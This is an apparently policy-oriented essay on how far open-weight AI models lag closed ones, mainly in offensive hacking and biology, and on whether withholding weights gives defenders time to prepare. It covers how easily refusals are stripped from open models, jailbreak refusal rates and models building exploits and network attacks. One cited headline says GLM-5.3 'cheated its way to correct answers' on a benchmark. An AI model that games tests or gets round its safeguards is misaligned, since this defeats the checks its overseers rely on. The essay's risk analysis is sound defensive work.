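Filtering training data works best when a skill depends on facts that appear in few documents, but attacking software depends much more on everyday programming skills. A model that can find and fix a mistake in a program can already do much of what an attacker needs, and the code that exploits the mistake is itself a program. If a developer removed hacking tutorials, the model would still learn the ability from ordinary code, bug reports and manuals. Removing those too would make the model much worse at writing software, which is what many customers want it for. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem because offensive hacking and defensive security are so closely linked.

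Missing information is also easier to supply in hacking. An agent attacking a program can often read the program's code and documentation, try an idea on a copy and learn from the error message, so a gap in what it remembers from training may add only a few steps. Poor persistence and planning were the main limits on gpt-oss's hacking ability, and developers are trying hard to improve both for legitimate work. If someone did remove hacking skill from open models, defenders who run those models themselves, such as Hugging Face's security team, would lose it too.

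A determined user can turn an open model that refuses harmful requests into one that doesn't in about ten minutes. Refusals still protect people who use the model unmodified, and they may discourage someone acting on impulse. But anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights should judge it by what it can do once the refusals are removed, as Tse and colleagues recommend. Safety training before release adds a meaningful delay only if the model also lacks the dangerous ability. Developers can sometimes keep dangerous biology abilities out of a model at a modest cost, though an attacker with the right data may be able to reverse this for less than $100. Nobody has yet shown how to do the same for hacking without also making the model worse at programming.

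## How far open models lag and when the lag matters

Because refusals are so easy to remove from open models, the effect of restriction depends on how long open models take to match closed ones and on what the closed models can do in the meantime.

### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a closed model's score on a test and find when an open-weight model first matches it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), so by raw scores it was between five and eight months behind.

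Epoch's headline figure is shorter, at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, then averaged the gaps. Because the scores are uncertain, it re-estimated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. This rule is generous to open models, since one that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

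In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. The increase to four months in the later estimate is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the later average covers only five months, while the earlier one covers almost three years.

Describing open models as "four months behind" makes the gap in capability sound smaller than it is. The best scores on Epoch's index have risen by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag should equal a gap of about 5 points. But when Epoch measured the gap in points directly, it found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, gaining 8 points takes more than six months, which fits the stricter estimate better. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

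### The forecast of 2023

The lag behind GPT-4 was much longer. The commenter in the 2023 forum discussion suspected that open models as capable as GPT-4 would not arrive that year or perhaps the next. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta released the 405B model 16 months later, in July 2024. The commenter was right that no open model would match GPT-4 in 2023, but one did in 2024.

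The reasoning behind the forecast was less accurate than the forecast itself, since the cost of training did not stop Meta from giving away a model of that class. Open developers took less time with the next big step, which was training models to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open model of this kind, came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

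### The lag in hacking

A general index may not reflect the skills that matter for misuse, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) produced the 4-to-7-month estimate mentioned earlier. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

The first test had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that usually need ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

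In the second test, the models attacked simulated company networks from start to finish. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and the 32-step attack on it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when new. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than the headline range on long attacks.

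AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it plans badly. Its figures measure the lag between release dates, when the lag is smallest, and the gap then grows every day until the next strong open model appears.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the lower end of the range. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, which put it four months behind, although its overall abilities were six months behind. Later estimates of the hacking lag are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, and that closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier.

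Nobody knows whether the lag will grow or shrink. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Mozilla used METR's measurements of the length of task each model can complete half the time, and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It calculated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy.

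Two months later, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might instead grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies in other Asian countries and closed developers had become better at preventing distillation. The nine-month figure is a projection, but the report gives some support to Amodei's claim that such measures can preserve the lead.

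### Why equal scores may not mean equal usefulness

An open model that matches a closed one on benchmarks may still be worse at a long, harmful project. Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, and on easy tests every strong model scores near 100%. In CAISI's evaluation on one school mathematics competition, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%.

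*How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

General benchmark scores may especially overstate an open model's hacking ability if it was trained on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, does well on standard benchmarks. But it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks from 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the leading US models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A US official has accused Moonshot of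 training Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which would contain little about advanced attacks because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. If this is right, a closed model's refusals also keep some dangerous skills out of models trained on its answers. This explanation is a guess, though, and a developer can teach a model hacking in other ways.

Ord's model and Mozilla's figures together suggest that an open model would have about a 30% chance of finishing a long project that the closed model finishes half the time.

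Open models are also more useful to a criminal than their scores suggest. CAISI and AISI tested the US models with some safeguards switched off, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. A criminal is therefore choosing between an open model with its full abilities available and a closed one that may refuse.

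Price matters too. At advertised rates, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs wouldn't help if the model failed at the same step every time.

### Why the lag matters only near a threshold

Suppose a harmful project becomes feasible once a model reaches some level of ability. Restricting closed models protects people mainly in the period after a closed model reaches that level and before an open model does. Before that period, no model can do the work, and afterward attackers can use the open model.

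Epoch's scores can illustrate this. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. If a project needed a score of 145, either model would be good enough, so withholding GPT-5.5 Pro's weights would not stop it. If it needed 170, neither model would be good enough. Withholding the weights would matter only if the project needed a score between 152 and 159. These thresholds are invented, because nobody has worked out what score any real crime requires.

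Real thresholds are also gradual. CAISI uses a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. The table shows what such a lead would mean for three invented tasks.

| Task | Closed model's chance | Open model's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 91% | 8 points |
| Middling | 50% | 9% | 41 points |
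| Hard | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points |

The same lead in ability matters most for the middling task. The other two rows hardly matter for ordinary crimes such as fraud. But the last row matters for a catastrophe that needs only one success, because if 1,000 people attempted the hard task, about ten would succeed with the closed model and about one with the open model.

This argument explains why estimates of marginal risk can differ so much between fields. It also means that the length of the lag alone doesn't determine whether restriction is worthwhile. A two-year lag wouldn't slow misuse of a capability that open models already have, while a three-month lag could be valuable if it came just after closed models became dangerous.

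### Biology

In biology, the threshold is hard to find. Developers have set their own, such as the "High" level that OpenAI used to judge gpt-oss. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger protections to new models in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, which is weaker than finding that they would. The companies presented the protections as a precaution.

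The UK AI Security Institute found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024. By late 2025, they exceeded the experts' level by up to 60% and were increasingly able to advise people during laboratory work. These results suggest that if novices lacked only expert answers, closed models would already have passed the threshold for helping them do harm.

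A laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that language models' ability to answer written test questions translates into much practical help. Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that they had 153 novices attempt harmless tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either language models or the internet alone. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

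The percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other, so chance could hide a real effect. A rough calculation from these numbers can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the novices' success rate, or that they made it much lower. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

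Open models have since caught up with the general abilities of those closed models, as Kimi K2.6's score against GPT-5 shows. There are then two main possibilities:

- The closed models of mid-2025 were already dangerous, as their developers feared they might be. In that case, open models may now offer similar help, and withholding another model of the same strength would protect few people.
- Those models were not yet dangerous, which fits the trial better. Restriction then matters if the newest closed models have crossed the threshold or are about to.

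Anthropic seems to consider its newest models dangerous enough to restrict. In 2026 it kept a bird flu researcher on weaker models, and it wants to check users before giving them access to the models' most advanced biological abilities. But these measures reflect the company's judgement of its own products, and they concern trained scientists more than novices.

The lag in biology is uncertain. The estimates above come from general benchmarks or hacking tests, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. An open model could be far behind in biology or close behind, depending on whether its developer filtered the training data. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

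### Hacking

Hacking involves many tasks that require different levels of capability, and open models are already capable enough for some of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November 2026 comparison by the Israeli company A Security, which planted flaws in web applications built for the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run. GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching the best of the five closed models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

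The test included no Anthropic models. A Security ran every model in the company's own four-agent system and gave each the same 100 leads, so the system did part of the planning. That probably helps models that are weak at planning the most, but a criminal can build or download a similar system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the models that scored zero in Anthropic's test of attacks on Chrome, so an open model can do very well at one kind of hacking and fail completely at another.

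Open models can also exploit the delay between when a flaw is fixed and when users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the update reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Open models still lag on longer and harder attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, on average, while the leading US models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. At that success rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attacker on a real network might be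 stopped before making ten attempts.

| Task | Open models | Closed models | What restriction can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find planted flaws in web applications | Up to 93% per run | Up to 86% per run | Very little |
| Turn published Firefox fixes into attacks | GLM-5.3 succeeded for six releases | Not compared | Very little |
| Take over a small, weakly defended network | Kimi K3: 1 run in 10 | Best models: 6 or 7 runs in 10 | Make success less reliable |
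| Gain full control through flaws in Chrome's engine, July 2026 | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Leading US models: 20 of 41 on average | A great deal, until a better open model appeared |

The last row was soon out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and in Anthropic's test it built working attacks on Chrome almost as often as Mythos did. The two tests used different set-ups, so their percentages aren't comparable, but Kimi K3 scored zero on the hardest part of one and on all of the other. A single open release removed much of the protection for this task within weeks. Z.ai planned a staged release that would hold the weights back for only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

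GLM-5.3 can nearly match Mythos on one task and still be six to seven months behind on a broad index, because the index averages over many skills. An attacker needs only the skills used in the attack, so the lag on each dangerous task is more useful to defenders, though it is harder to measure and a single release can eliminate it. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

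### Who can run the largest models

The lag is longer for people without expensive computers. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but very few people can run it at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Tom's Hardware reports that its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. To offer it to users, Mozilla recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A smaller set-up needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

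Smaller open models are much less capable. On the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A dangerous ability may therefore reach people first through a closed service, some months later through an open model that needs a rack of machines, and perhaps a year after that first release through a model that runs on a home computer.

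Hardware is a weaker barrier for anyone willing to rent it. Hosting companies offer the large open models cheaply (the run with GLM-5.2 cost $46), but they may monitor what their customers do. Attackers who rent only the machines and run the model themselves get more privacy, but this takes more skill and money, and it leaves a payment record unless they use somebody else's account. A state or an organised criminal group can manage all this, so it faces a lag close to the published four to seven months. An amateur who wants to work unobserved at home may have to wait about a year.

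## How long restriction would have to last

An open model that arrives four months late does little harm if people have used those months to protect themselves. Restriction of a single capability, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, has to last until defences against it are ready. Restriction as a general practice has to continue as long as new models bring new dangerous capabilities. A developer could publish a two-year-old model that the world has adapted to and still withhold its newest one.

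A developer can't publish only the harmless part of a model's weights, though. If software companies need one year to prepare for a model's hacking skills and health authorities need five to prepare for its skills in biology, the developer has to withhold the whole model for five years, unless it kept the dangerous biology out of the training data.

### Lag and defence time

A closed model reaches some dangerous capability in month 0, and defenders start work at once. An open model reaches the same capability after a lag of L months, and the defences are ready after a defence time of D months. If D is longer than L, people are exposed for D − L months. For example, if the defence time is 12 months and the lag is 4, people are exposed for 8 months. If the developer had published the weights in month 0, they would have been exposed for 12 months.

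Restriction can't save more time than the lag, and it often saves less. Attackers who jailbreak the closed model or steal access to it don't have to wait for an open one. Defenders may also start late. If they begin two months after the closed model appears, their defences are ready in month 14 and the exposure lasts 10 months. If they don't start until an open model appears, they gain no time from the lag.

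Some defences protect people before they are complete, so a lag in attackers' access can reduce how exposed people are as well as for how long. Suppose a closed model reveals 1,200 software flaws, and companies repair 100 a month. If attackers have the same model from the start, they face an average of 600 open flaws over 12 months, or 7,200 "flaw-months". If they get it four months later, only 800 flaws remain, and the total is 3,200. The lag shortens the exposure by a third but reduces the total by 56%. At a steady repair rate, the share of flaw-months that remains is (1 − L/D)², where L is the lag and D is the time needed to repair every flaw. By contrast, a half-developed vaccine protects nobody, so a four-month lag would only shorten the exposure by four months.

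### After Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that open models lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, so an open model should have completed the attack between August and November. AISI describes this lag as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models.

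Epoch AI's results suggest a longer wait. On its index of hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model builds attacks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models had kept following that trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would have matched Mythos Preview after 11 to 14 months, in March 2027 at the earliest.

The first success came sooner than either estimate. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model had completed the attack in one of ten runs. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published the weights. If it did so by 27 July, the lag was between three and four months.

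But completing an attack once is much easier than completing it reliably. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 runs. GLM-5.3 seems to have no public result on the 32-step attack, so it is unclear whether any open model was as reliable as Mythos Preview by the end of November.

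Open models caught up at different speeds on other tasks. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Chrome almost as often as Mythos Preview, and Z.ai planned to publish its weights at the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. The lag was longer on 13 attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, in which a model has to choose a route through a network and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on a harder set. A defender who planned around the average lag would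 have been ready too late for some attacks.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic used the interval for selective access, giving Mythos Preview to chosen defenders while keeping it from the general public. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's skill at building attacks was one of the main reasons for releasing it this way, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues were most concerned that the model could turn individual flaws into usable tools and combine those into a complete attack. A daily.dev summary of the April announcement says that the first partners came from critical infrastructure, and that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

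The partners went on to find more than 10,000 flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until somebody writes a fix and they install it. The number of flaws found doesn't measure how many users were protected when GLM-5.3 arrived.

Making a flaw public also helps attackers. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3. Anthropic gave it public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40. Someone who installs updates once a month could be exposed to such an attack for weeks after the software company released a fix.

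OpenAI's own programme for defenders, Daybreak, gives them access to its cybersecurity models and other tools. In August OpenAI expanded the programme and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Moonshot had probably published Kimi K3's weights by then, so defenders who had waited for the permissive version started after an open model could already complete the 32-step attack.

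Selective access can give defenders more time by letting them start before the public gets the model. Selective access helps only the organisations that take part and the people who use their software. A hospital that doesn't take part benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but it still has to install the fixes and correct its own badly configured network.

No one has published a measured defence time for Mythos Preview's abilities, so the formula can't show whether the interval was long enough. Attackers were active during the interval. In August, researchers at Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

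### What stronger models change

AI models' hacking ability has been growing faster than AISI expected. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, Help Net Security reports.

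If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every T months, open models that lag closed ones by L months are behind by a factor of 2^(L/T). If T and L are both four months, the factor is 2, and it stays at 2 as the models improve. When closed models can do 16-hour tasks, open ones can do 8-hour tasks. A year later, the figures are 128 and 64 hours, so the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64.

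That steady ratio doesn't stop open models from becoming capable of a particular attack. Suppose an attack becomes possible once a model can do 64-hour tasks. Counting from the same starting point, closed models can do them after eight months and open models after twelve. An attack that requires 128-hour tasks becomes possible with each type of model four months later. For each attack, defenders have four months between when closed models can do it and when open models can, and their work on one attack may not protect them from the next.

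Another such interval has already begun. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no planted route for an attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test, and that a model solved it on its first use.

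The models began with a connection to the network but no login. They had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department, and AISI gave them no other instructions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

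The test was easier than an attack on a well-run company in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team. One of Windows' defences didn't work properly in the simulation, so AISI turned it off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still considers the result a conservative estimate of what the models can do, because better software around them or a human guide could improve it.

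OpenAI had expected something like this. It rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, although it had rated earlier models one level lower.

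OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. If defenders need 12 months to prepare for Mythos Preview's abilities, they won't be ready for those until April 2027.

This overlap occurs whenever dangerous capabilities arrive faster than people can prepare for them. Suppose a new one appears every four months and each takes 12 months to defend against. If developers published every model immediately, people would be exposed to three capabilities at any given time. With a four-month lag, they would be exposed to two. Getting down to one would require extending the lag to eight months, cutting the defence time to eight months, or making smaller changes to both. If developers stopped restricting models after a few years, the number would go back to three.

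Restriction could end safely if new models stopped bringing dangers that take longer to defend against than the lag lasts. Nothing suggests that hacking is close to that point. AISI said in December that there was no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow.

### Why even a ban would expire

A government that found the lag too short might consider banning open releases of strong models. Even if every developer obeyed, the ban would lose its effect over time, because building a model with a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper.

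Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on computing power. Chips that do more calculations per dollar improve that function, and so do algorithms that need fewer calculations. This has two effects:

- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it.
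- **The performance effect:** a given budget pays for a better model each year, so the largest spenders can stay ahead.

In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with a dangerous new capability. A medium-sized company can afford to train one later, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large company has a much better model, but the individual's model still has the dangerous capability.

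Judging by the paper's figures, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of more than three a year. AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing power needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 3.8 a year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the cost, which would be a factor of about 3.2 a year.

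If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln(C/B) / ln r years for a model that costs C to come within a budget of B. The table applies this to a model that costs $100 million, about what OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4.

| Attacker's budget | If costs fall 3 times a year | If costs fall 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
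| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

These are rough estimates. The rates that Pilz and colleagues cite date from 2023 or earlier, and two of them concern image recognition. A model that costs $1 billion would take another 1.3 to 2.1 years to come within each budget. Besides money, training a large model takes skilled engineers and suitable data.

On the other hand, an attacker can start from a model that has already been released. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training a developer gives a model after the expensive first stage. If a government had banned new open releases in July 2026, GLM-5.2 would still have been available to download, and a group with enough skill and computing power could have tried to repeat Z.ai's further training on it. A ban therefore stays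 effective longest for abilities far beyond those of every model already released.

Some dangerous models may also need little computing power even when they are first developed. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-3. They think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. A ban that applied only to general-purpose models trained with a lot of computing power would not cover these tools.

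A successful ban would still give defenders much more time than they have now. A criminal group with $1 million would wait between 2.6 and 4.2 years instead of a few months, which would be more than enough time if defences took 12 months to build. But it would be hard to apply the ban to everyone who can spend $100 million, including companies in countries that want open models to spread.

### Making the lag longer

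Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the mildest way to lengthen the lag. Two extra weeks of delay would shorten an eight-month exposure to seven and a half months. A longer delay would do more, but only until another company published a similar model. If Z.ai waited a year but Moonshot waited only eleven days, attackers would use Moonshot's model.

Tse and colleagues propose deciding when to delay a model's release by placing it in a green, yellow or red zone according to its risk. Under their framework, developers can publish a green model, should stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. The zone depends partly on how well society can withstand the harm, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once defences have improved. This is the same idea as waiting out the defence time, but the framework relies on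 overall judgement and doesn't calculate a number of months.

The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. That could be a mistake when defences take longer to prepare than open models take to catch up. Suppose an open model is eight months behind the frontier and defenders need 12 months to prepare for its abilities. Publishing it would still expose people for four months, despite its distance from the frontier. The framework's red lines for particular dangers might catch such a case, if developers apply them.

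The framework is voluntary, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for open releases as of July 2025. One company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous. The paper proposed that developers release stronger models openly only with credible evidence that the risks can be reduced.

Laws at that time did little to fill the gap. The European Union had a voluntary code that advised developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to take safety measures before release. China's rules covered open-weight models but focused on content, intellectual property and users' rights. The United States had no enforceable rules on open-weight models, though Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones.

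Limits on copying closed models' outputs could slow developers who rely on distillation. They may already have had some effect, if distillation explains why Kimi K3 was weak at building attacks, as The Decoder suggests. But they would probably have done less to slow GLM-5.3. Z.ai says it improved that model's hacking skills by letting it practise in controlled environments, where it could presumably learn from what worked without copying another model's answers.

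An agreement that included Chinese developers would help most, because the strongest open models discussed here come from them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in late November that he hoped for a global agreement on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, but so far the agreement has no proposed terms. Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which suggests that at least one Chinese company accepts the principle of delaying dangerous releases, but Z.ai has put that principle into practice for only two weeks.

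### Making the defence time shorter

In the simple formula, taking a month off the defence time helps as much as adding a month to the lag. Better defences also protect people from attackers who have broken into a closed model, and they don't depend on foreign developers' cooperation.

Finding flaws is probably no longer the slowest step in securing software. Z.ai said in August that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 rated critical or highly severe, and that some were in the core of the Linux operating system. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. If both open and closed models can find flaws this quickly, the delay comes from repairing them. A programme that gave maintainers more reports without more help could lengthen the queue of repairs.

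The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is trying to get organisations to start earlier. After the Zero Energy result, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, urged them to revisit their risk assessments and said that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency had already encouraged them to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. The number that have done so matters as much as the advice, because attackers can target those that haven't.

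Developers can also give defenders more help than they give the public. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. If sorting accounts this way works, a developer can offer a strict service to the public and a permissive one to vetted defenders. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the 8.5% of forbidden requests that Astra didn't refuse may be enough for someone who can make many attempts.

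Amodei expects defences in biology to take years. Screening DNA orders might work sooner. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences before they ship it. Tse and colleagues count mandatory screening among the measures that make a society more resilient. Screening could prevent some attacks before anyone has a vaccine, but only if nearly all suppliers do it, because a customer turned away by one company can try another. It would also be less reliable against a newly designed toxin that isn't on any list.

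### Can defence keep up?

Seth Herd predicted in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that defence would eventually fail. If so, some capabilities would have no finite defence time in the formula, and a temporary lag would only postpone the harm. The global monitoring he thought necessary would include breaking all encryption. In his later comment he expected a relatively slow path from early general AI to really frightening systems, which he thought would help people solve alignment. A slower path would also leave more time between one dangerous capability and the next, but it wouldn't make defence easier than attack.

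Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful about some fields. The developers who spend the most will usually have the strongest models, which they can use to protect people from weaker ones. In cybersecurity, a leading model could find the flaws that weaker models will be able to exploit, and companies could repair them before those models spread. Even if the leaders' models stopped improving and others caught up, the leaders could run more copies and search more software.

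This defence works only when repairs are quick enough, and a better model doesn't guarantee that. But a repaired flaw stays repaired for everyone who installs the fix, a lasting gain for defenders that is missing from Herd's argument. According to daily.dev's summary of its April announcement, Anthropic predicted that attackers might benefit more during the transition and defenders in the long run.

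The tests so far can't show whether that is right. AISI's networks have had no human or AI team responding to an attack, and the NCSC says the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team. In April, AISI said it would build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses. A more direct test would have a strong closed model defend a network against a weaker open model, with enough runs to measure how large a lead the defender needs.

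Biology may be closer to what Herd feared. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. A lead in ability doesn't help much when harm is easier to cause than to undo. They want governments to act early to restrict the spread of capabilities like this.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts that most capabilities will spread and argues that society should use the interval beforehand to adapt. Her approach doesn't assume that the strongest model will always protect everyone, or that defenders will win every contest for ever, which Herd's argument seems to require. But it does require people to know that the interval has begun.

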